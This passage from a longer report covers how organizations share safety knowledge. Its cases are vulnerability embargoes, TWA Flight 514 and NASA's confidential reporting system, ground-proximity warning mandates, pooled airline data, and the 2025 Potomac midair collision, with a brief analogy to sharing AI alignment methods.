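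The case for a short list depends on how often members leak. If each organization has the same chance *q* of leaking in any month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* organizations leaks within *m* months is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*nm*</sup>

Suppose each company has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking a secret in any given month. If ten companies know the secret for six months, the chance of a leak is 26 percent. Telling 50 more companies at the start raises it to 84 percent, but telling them only for the last month raises it to 42 percent. Telling some companies late is therefore a reasonable compromise, and Intel did this with some computer makers. Manion reported only a few leaks by organizations that CERT/CC had told in confidence, in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years, which suggests that the real monthly chance is low. With Spectre and Meltdown, the public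 patches would have given the secret away even if every insider had kept quiet.

Deciding whether to include governments on such a list is harder. Manion thought the companies should have told the US government sooner, if only to reduce the surprise, but he recognized that vendors worry about which governments to include and what those governments would do with the information. Microsoft already gave some governments five days' warning of new flaws, but the news of Spectre and Meltdown came out six days early, before that warning was due.

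### Rules for the next shared flaw

In June 2017, the month Horn sent his report, an international association of incident response teams called FIRST published guidance for flaws that affect many vendors. Manion therefore asked for existing practice to be used differently. Companies that make the flawed part should be told about a flaw first, followed by those that build on the part and can help with the fix. In rare cases, major service providers and operators of critical infrastructure should also be told before the public. The embargo should be shorter when more organizations know about the flaw.

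Intel had changed its approach by August 2018, when researchers disclosed a related flaw called Foreshadow. Intel told Linux developers earlier and allowed everyone involved to talk to one another. Kroah-Hartman said Windows and Linux developers had also begun fixing bugs for each other.

The Linux developers then wrote down their terms in *Embargoed hardware issues*, part of the Linux kernel documentation. A company that reports a hardware flaw should list everyone else it has told, so that they can work together. The developers can bring in any expert they need, and the company has five working days to object. The developers cannot sign nondisclosure agreements, because the kernel community is not a legal body, so they pledge secrecy instead. Anyone who breaks the pledge loses access to the current case and all later ones, which is a serious penalty for people who expect to work together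 for years. Gleixner reported in 2019 that all the major companies had agreed to the process.

The embargo must be as short as the technical work allows, and nobody may extend it to suit a conference talk. When it ends, the developers publish the fixes to everyone at the same time, but a small cloud company with no engineer on the response team gets no advance warning.

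## TWA Flight 514, confidential reports and the ground-proximity warning

In 1974, US airlines had no regular way to warn one another about hazards. That October, a United Airlines crew descended too early while approaching Washington, narrowly missed a mountain and landed safely. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, the crew of Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

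The US government responded to the crash with a confidential system for reporting near misses, which collects operating data. It also made airlines install a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. The device, which a company was already selling, embodied design knowledge.

### The clearance at 44 miles

TWA Flight 514 was a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport on December 1, 1974. High crosswinds had stopped landings there, so the captain diverted to Dulles, west of the city. In its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, reconstructed the rest of the flight from the plane's recorders and from testimony.

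Shortly after 11:04 a.m., the controller cleared the aircraft to approach runway 12 while it was level at 7,000 feet, 44 nautical miles from the airport. He gave no minimum altitude. The approach chart showed a minimum of 1,800 feet for the part of the route nearest the airport and 3,400 feet for the part before it. The captain said 1,800 feet was "the bottom", and the first officer began to descend.

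During the descent, the captain noticed the 3,400-foot minimum, discussed it with the crew and decided that it did not apply because they had been cleared for the approach. The chart made this mistake easier. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, the chart's side view covered only the last six miles, where 1,800 feet was safe, so the crew could find the higher minimum only on the overhead view. The aircraft hit the west slope of Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, 25 nautical miles from Dulles.

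The controller thought the crew were doing their own navigation and were therefore responsible for staying clear of the ground. The crew thought a controller who had them on radar would not clear them for an approach until they were past all obstacles. Half an hour earlier, another captain had received a similar clearance far from the airport. He asked for the minimum altitude, accepted radar guidance and landed safely.

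Three of the Board's five members concluded that the probable cause was the crew's decision to descend, which they attributed to unclear air traffic procedures. The other two denied that anyone had been confused about terms. They blamed the controller for not giving an altitude limit, and the pilots for neither following the chart nor asking for clarification.

### What United knew

In January 1974 an airline invited its pilots to report safety incidents to the company, anonymously if they wished, and promised not to punish them. The Board did not name the airline, but NASA's *ASRS* identifies it as United. That October one of its crews reported that they had been cleared for the same approach, looked at the side view of the chart and descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out. They realized what they had done only when they reviewed the chart on the ground.

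United investigated and contacted the Dulles control tower. Its representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch flights on radar when they had time. United also reviewed the chart with several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. It decided it did not need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. It sent its crews a notice that the words "cleared for approach" generally put them on their own, and that they should not start down to the final altitude before checking the other minimums.

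United's notice might not have saved Flight 514, because the captain had the correct altitude in front of him and found a reason to disregard it. But his reason was the misunderstanding that the notice corrected.

The obstacles to sharing United's notice were that the airline had found an explanation that satisfied it and that the FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report this kind of hazard. Witnesses told the Board that people kept such incidents to themselves because they feared punishment. United does not seem to have kept quiet to gain an advantage over TWA. It would have lost almost nothing by passing on the notice, so *G* in the two-firm model was close to zero.

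The US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots might take "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend without restriction. The FAA could have changed the procedure for every airline at once, and the Board listed its failure to act for several years as a contributing factor. A better channel for sharing reports would therefore not have been enough on its own.

### Why NASA collects the reports

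In spring 1975, before the Board had finished its investigation, the FAA opened its own reporting program and offered a limited waiver of punishment to people who used it. But the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licenses, and Reynard recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation had misgivings about giving it sensitive reports. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does research on aviation as well as space, to take over the program. NASA could not punish anyone, and it wanted the data for its own studies of human error.

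The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened on April 15, 1976. Reynard later directed it. The FAA pays for the system but has agreed not to ask who filed a report, and NASA has agreed not to tell the FAA.

Reporters get two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish people, a rule Reynard considered essential to any such system. Second, there is a waiver of penalties, which matters when the FAA learns of a violation from someone else. For example, if a controller tells the FAA that a pilot strayed from the assigned altitude, the FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot can prove that he or she reported the event to NASA within 10 days.

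The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) adds three conditions. The violation must be inadvertent, it must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Pilots can file as many reports as they like, but because of the last condition they can use the waiver only about once every five years.

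| What the report describes | Who sees the reporter's name | Protection from the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| An inadvertent violation | NASA only | The FAA cannot use the report, and waives the penalty if the pilot meets the conditions |
| A deliberate violation that is not a crime | NASA only | The FAA cannot use the report, but can punish the pilot on other evidence |
| An accident | NASA, the NTSB and the FAA | None |
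| A crime | NASA, the Justice Department and the FAA | None |

The FAA tightened the original waiver in 1979 after a dispute about whether reporters needed it at all. Reynard thought the tighter terms had probably saved the program. The FAA still had to enforce its rules, and he expected that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the program.

### From a report to an alert

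Every report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts read each report within five working days. The staff includes experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. Reports aren't anonymous from the start, mainly so that an analyst who wants to know more can telephone the reporter. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. The analysts also remove the names of other people and companies, and NASA destroys the original report. According to the FAA, nobody's confidentiality has been breached since NASA took over.

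Removing company names also keeps airlines from using the reports against competitors. A TWA pilot can learn from a United crew's mistake without finding out that the crew worked for United, so TWA cannot use the report in its advertising.

When a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an account without names to whoever can fix it. NASA sends urgent cases as alert bulletins and others as "For Your Information" notices, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. After one notice in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport said it would repaint, enlarge and move an X on closed pavement so that pilots would not think the pavement was in use. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of pilots' accounts and a free database that anyone can search.

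NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert from its reporting system. Connell defends this limit in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, arguing that people would report less if they thought the system favored one side. In its first quarter, in 1976, the system sent out 130 alert bulletins and received responses about 108 of them, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. That is a good record for a system with no enforcement powers, but a response does not always mean that the problem was fixed.

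The system began with about 400 reports a month. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. February 2026 was a fairly quiet month, with 8,846 reports and 36 alerts. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent in just over half of the reports.

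### Why the reports do not yield rates

These totals cannot show whether flying is becoming more dangerous. If *N* is the number of incidents in a month and *r* is the share that people report, the number of reports is

*N* × *r*

and NASA knows only the result. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in a month and people report 10 percent of them, which makes 100 reports. A year later there are only 600 incidents, but more pilots have heard of the system and they report 20 percent. NASA now receives 120 reports, and flying looks more dangerous although incidents have fallen by 40 percent.

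The share *r* also differs from group to group, so the number of reports can't be used to compare how dangerous each group's work is. Flight attendants sent in 1,302 reports in February 2026 and controllers only 266, but controllers also have their own reporting program, and each group has its own reasons to report. Some pilots file mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule, though the FAA says this is becoming less common. NASA doesn't generally check whether the accounts are accurate, and comparisons with flight recorder data show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

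The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends, and recommends them for finding hazards. One report is enough to show that a chart is misleading, and United had such a report in October 1974. Reports can also explain why a mistake happened, which a flight recorder usually cannot. Airlines also pool data from flight recorders, which is better for measuring rates because the recorders run on every flight, whether or not the crew notices anything wrong.

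Dennis Murphy, an airline pilot, writes on Econlib that airlines share their safety methods rather than guard them as trade secrets, even though a good safety record is a competitive advantage. One reader objected that a selfish airline could pretend to take part, learning from the others while holding back its own best ideas, and another asked how anyone would know if an airline did this.

ASRS largely avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on airlines' willingness to share. The pilot who made the mistake decides whether to report it and receives the protection. Airlines' internal reporting programs are more vulnerable. NASA warns that companies may be tempted to suppress information that embarrasses them or helps a competitor, although most of the airline programs it knew of in the early 2000s supported sharing their reports with ASRS. But pilots can report only what they see, so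 if an airline's engineers invented a better way to prevent crashes, pilots' reports wouldn't contain the design.

### How the ground-proximity warning works

Flight 514's crash was what investigators call controlled flight into terrain, in which pilots unknowingly fly a working aircraft into the ground. In the late 1960s this was the leading cause of fatal aircraft accidents in the United States, according to Honeywell Aerospace. Don Bateman, an engineer at the aircraft electronics maker Sundstrand, began working on a device that would warn pilots in time to climb.

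An ordinary altimeter uses air pressure to measure height above sea level, so it doesn't show how far the plane is above the terrain. A radio altimeter measures that distance by bouncing a signal off the ground directly below. Flight 514 had one, and it sounded a warning at 500 feet above the ground, 7 seconds before impact, and again at 100 feet, 1 second before impact. The Board concluded that the crew probably could not have reacted any faster.

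Bateman's ground-proximity warning system (GPWS) also uses the radio altimeter, but it calculates how fast the ground is approaching. If *h* is the height above the ground and *c* is the speed at which that height is shrinking, the time left is roughly

*h* / *c*

In its last 7 seconds, Flight 514 was flying almost level, but the mountain was rising beneath it, so the gap closed at about 70 feet per second. At that rate, an aircraft 1,400 feet above the ground has about 20 seconds before impact. A ground-proximity warning system (GPWS) gives a spoken warning when the closing speed passes a threshold. It also warns pilots who are descending too fast, losing height after takeoff, flying low without the aircraft set up to land, or dropping below the proper path to the runway.

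GPWS measures only the distance to the ground directly below the aircraft, so the warning comes late if the ground ahead rises very steeply. It also gives less protection once the crew has set the aircraft up to land, because the aircraft is then supposed to be approaching the ground.

Bateman's enhanced system, EGPWS, came out in 1996. It takes the aircraft's position from GPS satellites, finds it on a stored map of the world's terrain and checks what lies ahead. At 230 knots, roughly the speed of Flight 514, an aircraft covers almost four nautical miles in a minute, so checking that far ahead can give about a minute's warning. But the system depends on an accurate position, and Honeywell's latest version has better protection against GPS interference.

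### A compulsory purchase

The ground-proximity warning system (GPWS) existed before Flight 514 crashed, but most commercial aircraft did not have it. According to the FAA (1998), studies from the early 1970s had found that it could have prevented many crashes of this kind. In December 1974, the same month as the crash, the FAA published a rule requiring GPWS on large turbine-powered airliners by December 1975. Other countries' regulators followed.

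The two-firm model helps to explain why airlines had not all bought the device sooner. Aviation Week's obituary *Don Bateman, ‘Father’ Of Terrain Awareness Warning Systems, Dies At 91* gives a rate of 1.5 such crashes per million departures in the 1960s. At that rate, an airline with 20,000 departures a year could expect a crash about every 33 years. The managers who paid for the device would probably have retired before it prevented one, and in the meantime a rival without it would have had lower costs. Once the FAA required it, every US airline had to pay, so buying it no longer put an airline at a disadvantage to the others.

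Sundstrand, which owned the design, also gained by spreading it. It sold equipment to airlines and did not compete with them, so each airline that adopted GPWS was a customer. *G*, the advantage that a firm gives up by sharing, was therefore negative. Patents protected the design from copying. AIN (2023) reports that Bateman held 40 US and 80 foreign patents, which covered terrain avoidance and several other kinds of aircraft equipment. Engineers usually sign such patents over to their employers, and Honeywell, which Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman* describes as Sundstrand's successor, still sells the system. Arrow's paradox was not an obstacle either, because airlines bought a finished product and could see what it did without learning how to build one.

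The same thing happened with the enhanced system. The FAA commissioned two studies from the Volpe Center, a government transport research institute. According to *TAWS* (2006), a report to a joint safety team of industry and government, the studies found that the system could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of the crashes they analyzed. In March 2000 the FAA issued a rule requiring terrain warning with a look-ahead function on turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats. New aircraft had to have it from March 2002 and existing ones by March 2005. Soon after the rule came out, FlightGlobal reported that Honeywell already had orders for almost 11,000 of its systems. Some of those customers might have bought the system without a rule, but the FAA had proposed the rule in August 1998, so they had had time to anticipate it.

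Requiring a patented product by law can give the patent holder a captive market. The FAA (2000) reduced this risk by writing its rule to allow any "terrain awareness and warning system" (TAWS) that met its standard, because it expected other companies to develop their own. Universal Avionics was already the second company to offer one. NIST had a similar problem with the patents on Kyber, but it needed a design that was free to use, while the FAA needed only more than one seller.

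The NBAA (2000), which represents companies that operate business aircraft, complained that the rule seemed to ignore their excellent safety record. A small operator with few flights does get less benefit from each device than a busy airline. But exempting operators because of their safety records would excuse almost any operator that had not yet had such a crash, since these crashes are rare for everyone.

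If an AI developer discovered an alignment method, its most important customers would also be its competitors, which was not true of Sundstrand. A regulator would also have trouble deciding whether to require the method. The Volpe Center could review past crashes and check whether a warning would have come in time, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by misaligned AI.

### What happened to the accident rate

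The crash rate that Aviation Week put at 1.5 per million departures had fallen to 0.15 by 2015. According to the FAA, the rate fell from one in every 3 million flights to fewer than one in 20 million, or from about 0.33 per million to less than 0.05. The starting rates differ widely, perhaps because the figures cover different airlines or years, but both rates fell by at least 85 percent.

Bateman's devices account for only part of the improvement. After Flight 514, the FAA also told controllers to include altitude limits in clearances like the one the crew misread. It added an alarm to controllers' radar for aircraft that strayed from their altitude, and chart makers made the minimum altitudes clearer. The Volpe studies are more direct evidence for the enhanced system, though their results depend on the assumption that pilots would have obeyed the warning.

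Aviation Week notes that most of the remaining crashes around 2015 happened in places where regulators did not require any version of the terrain warning system. These places may also have had worse radar and training, but airlines there could have bought the same equipment from the same suppliers.

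## Pooled airline data and the 2025 Washington collision

Pilots who report to NASA can describe only what they notice. US airlines also pool recordings from routine flights and reports from their own staff, under a norm that airlines do not compete on safety. The pool, called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), had 45 member airlines by 2024. Yet on January 29, 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Over the preceding years, government computers had recorded thousands of close encounters between airplanes and helicopters there.

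### The norm against competing on safety

"We don't compete on safety," Delta Air Lines tells its employees, in a message that IATA's *Safety Leadership in Practice* (2026) reproduces. Delta adds that it shares its best practices and data to make the whole industry safer. (IATA, the International Air Transport Association, represents airlines.)

The norm is easiest to see in advertising. Airlines like to point out that flying is safer than traveling by land and that it keeps getting safer. But they rarely compare their own record with a rival's, as the transport economist Savage notes in *Competition on the Basis of Safety*. Baladi, who writes about brands, thinks most airlines stopped advertising safety because they believed better aircraft had led passengers to take it for granted.

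A few companies have broken the pattern and regretted it. In April 1967 Pacific Air Lines tried to be honest about flying in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement written by the comedian Stan Freberg. Within days its vice president of marketing and director of advertising had lost their jobs, according to Fly the Branded Skies' *Why safety isn’t safe*. In 1999 Airbus was losing sales to Boeing's twin-engine 777, so it advertised its four-engine jet with a picture of a stormy ocean and a hint that passengers over the Pacific would want four engines. Slate's *The Aviation Industry Can’t Give In to the Temptation to Compete* (2020) calls the campaign ill-advised.

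An airline that could advertise a lower risk of crashing would lose a selling point if it told its rivals how to match it. As long as airlines follow the norm of not advertising safety, *G*, the advantage a firm gives up by sharing, stays small. But the norm also makes better methods less profitable to look for, because an airline that finds one earns less from it.

### Why airlines keep to it

A common explanation is that airlines share a reputation, because a crash at one frightens passengers away from all of them. Share prices only partly support this, because studies by Bosch and colleagues and by Ho and colleagues found that some crashes help rivals. An airline's shareholders may therefore gain from a small accident at a close rival. Savage judges that the long-term effect on the share price is limited even for the airline that crashed.

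Shared reputation may still be enough reason to help a rival, because nobody can be sure in advance whether a hazard will kill a few people or hundreds.

Savage looks at what passengers know. Economic theory predicts that two airlines on the same route should choose different levels of safety, because they would then compete less on price. The safer one could charge nervous passengers more, and the other could sell cheaper tickets to everyone else. Let *p*<sub>H</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub> be the fares on the safer and the less safe airline, and *S*<sub>H</sub> and *S*<sub>L</sub> the chances of completing a flight without a crash. In Savage's model, a passenger has no preference between the two if the value he or she places on avoiding a crash is

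(*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>) / (*S*<sub>H</sub> − *S*<sub>L</sub>)

Suppose the safer airline crashes once in 10 million flights and the other twice, and a ticket on the safer one costs $1 more. Passengers who would pay more than $10 million to avoid a crash choose the safer airline, and everyone else takes the cheaper one.

But passengers don't know these crash rates and could not easily work them out. If each airline made a million flights a year, the safer one would crash about once a decade and the other about twice. Savage concludes that airlines offer similar levels of safety because passengers would not notice an unusually safe airline and so would not pay extra to fly on it. In this example, even well-informed passengers would probably not pay much more, since halving such a small risk is worth only a dollar or so per ticket.

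Passengers' ignorance also lets an airline cut its spending on safety and still pass for an ordinary carrier. Savage identifies a limit to this. If *e*(*S*) is what the airline spends per flight to reach safety level *S*, and *D* is what a crash would cost it, its expected cost per flight is

*e*(*S*) + (1 − *S*)*D*

Below a certain level of safety, the airline would save money by being more careful, because expected crash costs would fall by more than the extra spending. But *D* includes only the airline's own losses and the compensation it has to pay, so the level of safety that suits the airline may be lower than the one that suits its passengers.

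William Voss, then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, thought silence about such differences hurt the better airlines. In *Gentlemen's Agreement* (Voss, 2010), he wrote that many leading airlines did far more than the law required, and that a competitor that did only the minimum could use its lower costs to drive them out of business. Regulators could not easily raise the minimum because flying was already so safe that they could seldom show a new rule would soon save a life. He wanted the industry to set higher standards publicly and name the companies that refused to follow them.

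Voss was right that the norm protects careless airlines as well as careful ones. But if airlines expected to be shamed with their own data, the least safe would have the most reason to withhold it. Publishing whether an airline passed a safety audit carries less of this risk. IATA already requires its members to pass one, so outsiders can see that a member met a standard without seeing its near misses. This helps the more careful airlines only if the standard is well above the legal minimum.

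### From crash investigations to pooled data

In August 1996, after a series of crashes, the White House set up a commission on aviation under Vice President Al Gore. In February 1997 the commission called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, according to Matthews (2007) in *A Stellar CAST*. A second commission, created by Congress, recommended the same cut. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2000 that fatal commercial accidents could otherwise rise to nine a year by 2007.

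The FAA and the industry founded the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to work toward this goal. CAST studied past crashes and agreed on measures, which it calls safety enhancements, to prevent similar ones. For example, a manufacturer might agree to change a design, or airlines might agree to change how they train pilots.

Once crashes become rare, airlines can learn little from them, and a single airline may not see enough near misses to learn from those instead. *Data Sharing* (Voss, 2012) gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors failed. Such failures were so rare that even a large airline could not have foreseen the danger. When airlines compared their records after the crash, they found about a dozen similar cases.

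Suppose a fault appears once in every million flights. An airline with 200,000 flights a year can expect 0.2 cases a year, and a pool with 10 million flights can expect 10. If μ is the expected number, the chance of seeing at least two cases, enough to suggest a pattern, is roughly

1 − (1 + μ)*e*<sup>−μ</sup>

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The chance is less than 2 percent for the airline alone and more than 99.9 percent for the pool. Small operators gain the most from pooling, an argument NBAA makes to operators of business aircraft.

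### How ASIAS works

The FAA and the industry launched ASIAS in October 2007. Rosenkrans (2011), in *No Turning Back*, and the accident report on the Washington collision describe how it handles data:

1. An airline signs an agreement with MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that runs the pool with FAA money. MITRE neither regulates airlines nor competes with them.
2. The airline supplies data from its flight recorders and reports that its staff have filed under a promise of no punishment.
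3. MITRE removes names, combines the data with other airlines' and adds sources such as radar tracks and weather records.
4. Analysts look for patterns, such as an airport where many crews approach the runway too fast or too high. An executive board of industry and government members must approve the analyses.
5. Each airline can compare itself with the combined figures for the others on a private website.
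6. CAST receives the findings and decides whether to adopt a safety enhancement. ASIAS then checks later flights to see whether it worked.

By April 2011, analysts could search data from 7.7 million flights and 83,000 reports by airline staff. Several of the safety enhancements developed from this data by then aimed to reduce unnecessary collision alarms, for example by keeping streams of traffic farther apart. *State-Industry Data Collection, Analysis and Information Sharing for Aviation Safety*, a 2019 paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, says that the last 22 enhancements CAST had adopted all drew on voluntary safety programs.

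Paul Morell, a US Airways captain and one of the board's chairs, told AeroSafety World, the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, that in return his airline could find out whether other airlines had the same problem it had at a particular airport. It could not find out which ones, so the comparison was no use for advertising.

Airlines that do not contribute still receive most of the results, partly through meetings that the FAA and the industry hold twice a year. This makes free riding easy, but members get the results earlier and can compare their own flights with everyone else's. They also give up little by contributing, because they already collect the data for their own use.

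### What regulators and investigators may not do

An airline has good reason to withhold evidence that the FAA could use to fine it, so ASIAS lets FAA staff use only combined or de-identified data outside the program, and nobody may use the pool to punish an airline. Voss credits a special US law that lets regulators accept such data without having to act on every mistake it reveals. In many other countries, the law requires regulators to prosecute any violation they learn about, which makes similar pools harder to build. Europe and Asia had nevertheless begun their own by 2019.

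The FAA expects airlines to consider the risks that CAST and ASIAS identify, and may watch an airline more closely if it has not, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. An airline that has considered a risk can still decide against the measure CAST adopted to address it.

Crash investigators face tight limits too. Under an agreement from November 2012, the NTSB can ask for help from ASIAS only after an accident in the United States that involves a US airline. If ASIAS accepts the request, investigators and ASIAS analysts study the data together at MITRE. The NTSB cannot publish any of it without the executive board's approval, though the data may help it decide where else to look. The agreement also bars everyone involved from using the data to measure the safety of a single contributor.

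AeroSafety World gives two examples. If an airliner ran off a runway because its crew was slow to raise the spoilers, the wing panels that help it stop, the NTSB could not publish a comparison between that crew and the industry norm. If an airliner landed short of the runway because of ice in its fuel system, the board would probably allow a comparison with other airlines' engine data, because that would show how a system behaves without singling out a crew or an airline. The rule helps keep airlines sharing data, but it can prevent the public from learning that one airline's crews do worse than others.

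### The fall in fatality risk

The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. The reference page *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)* credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities." Nobody can say how much of the fall would have happened without CAST, because there is no comparison group.

Almost none of the 83 percent improvement can be due to ASIAS, because the program began only about a year before the period ended. Some of it came from compulsory equipment, such as the look-ahead terrain warning that the FAA began to require during those years. CAST may have sped up other improvements by getting manufacturers, airlines and the FAA to act at the same time, but the 83 percent figure does not measure that effect.

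CAST next aimed to halve the risk again between 2010 and 2025. Fatal airline crashes had become so rare by then that a single accident could largely decide whether CAST met the goal.

### The collision over the Potomac

American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was arriving at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport from Wichita, Kansas, on the night of January 29, 2025. An Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a charted helicopter route, as part of a pilot's annual evaluation. The two aircraft collided at about 8:48 p.m., half a mile southeast of the airport. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls the collision the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

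Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33, where the jet was about to land. The helicopter was supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. In its final accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB calculated that a helicopter at that height over the east bank would have been about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal path to the runway. Farther out over the river, the gap was even smaller.

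Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see airplanes and stay clear of them. The Black Hawk's crew failed to do so and flew above the route's altitude limit. The Army had not made its pilots aware of how far off their altimeters could be. The jet's crew did not see the helicopter until about a second before impact.

In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB first named the FAA, which had put the route too close to the runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on earlier recommendations. The Board listed poor data sharing as a contributing factor.

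### What was on record

The accident report brings together counts of close encounters near the airport from separate systems:

| Record | Period | What it contained | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Reports that controllers must file | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls | FAA and ASIAS |
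| Reports to NASA | 1988 to 2024 | 33 close calls | Everyone |
| Collision alarms on airliners' recorders | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 cautions and 78 instructions to climb or descend, all caused by helicopters | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Radar data on airliners and helicopters | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA and ASIAS |
| FAA flight paths for Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, including 348 within 500 feet | FAA |
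| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None near the airport | Army |

These figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. The largest also exaggerates the danger, because aircraft can safely pass within a nautical mile of each other if the pilots can see each other, and the radar count does not show whether they could. Only 85 of the 15,214 encounters (coincidentally, also the number of pilot reports) were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, but that is still more than two a month over the 39 months.

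The airport looked fairly safe by the usual measure, which is how often airliners' collision-avoidance systems tell pilots to climb or descend. The system first gives a caution, "Traffic, traffic," and issues these instructions if the danger grows. From February 2020 to February 2025, pilots near the airport received 13.9 of them per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. The airport ranked 114th out of 257.

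The system does not give such instructions to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, because there would be too many false alarms. Airplanes landing on runway 33 crossed Route 4 below that height. The crew of Flight 5342 received a caution about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction, and they had been trained not to maneuver on a caution alone. Cautions could have revealed the problem at low altitude, but about half the airliners using the airport did not save them in the data sent to ASIAS.

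ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges farther from the airport, where airplanes were high enough to receive instructions. It had access to the radar data on close encounters but was not monitoring them. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the Board that the first post-crash estimates of close encounters, which came from ASIAS, conflicted with later ones. Investigators formed a separate group to determine what the various systems contained.

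### Who could have acted

Military helicopters made about four in five flights on the helicopter routes near the airport, but the Army did not belong to ASIAS. It also did not ask the FAA for data, and it had no program to analyze recordings from its helicopters. Defense Department policy required one, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to pay for it. The Army did not know how often helicopters were exceeding the altitude limit on the northern stretch of Route 4. According to FAA records from the 13 months up to the accident, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights there did so at least once.

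PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its data every month, but the data arrived three to six months late. PSA could not see the FAA's records of how close aircraft had come to each other and did not identify a heightened risk of collision at the airport. The pilots' and controllers' unions told the NTSB that they had not identified one either.

Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an alarm in an airliner, because no established process required anyone to tell them. Telling them would have taken little effort, and one operator that did find out changed its procedures.

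The FAA missed the danger even though it had most of the records. One of its computer programs flagged 874 risky encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years. The NTSB found that the reviewers paid more attention to whether anyone had broken a rule than to how dangerous the encounter was. The route itself was dangerous, so aircraft could follow the rules and still be at risk.

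Some people at the airport had recognized this long before. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and tower controllers formed a working group. It proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 next to the airport. The FAA did not adopt the idea, and members recalled that senior managers never explained why. The group also asked the FAA to mark the most dangerous places on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used such "hotspots" only for traffic on the ground.

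Better sharing would have given the Army a chance to correct its pilots' altitudes, and it might have led PSA to warn its crews. It would not have moved the helicopter route, because only the FAA could do that. As before Flight 514, people had already told the FAA about the hazard, and it did not have to give them a reasoned answer. Airlines and unions could not use CAST's voluntary measures to close a government route, but they could have pressed the FAA harder if they had seen its figures.

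### Changes since the collision

The FAA restricted helicopter traffic around the airport immediately after the crash, and on March 14, 2025, it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. It later removed the rest of the route and adjusted other routes. It has also begun using flight-path data to look for other places in the country where airplanes and helicopters fly too close together. In December 2025 it announced a single safety management system for the whole agency.

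The NTSB made 50 recommendations in its final report, including that the FAA define close encounters, publish a database of where they happen, and promptly tell everyone involved. A public database would be a sharp change from the secrecy of ASIAS, but it need not discourage airlines from sharing. The FAA can collect aircraft positions from its own radar, whereas it learns about a pilot's mistake only if the pilot or the airline is willing to report it.

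The Board also wants more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. It works with ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's own position and is already compulsory in crowded airspace. Flight 5342 did not have ADS-B In. In an NTSB simulation, a system based on ADS-B In would have warned the crew and told them where to look 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the caution they received. In November 2024, two months before the accident, the FAA told the NTSB that its existing rules were adequate and that it would not require more.

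An airline that installs such a display pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, because avoiding a collision saves both aircraft. A mandate therefore makes more sense for such displays than for a device that protects only its owner. The House and Senate passed competing bills, and in July 2026 the NTSB pressed them to agree on one, according to *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026).

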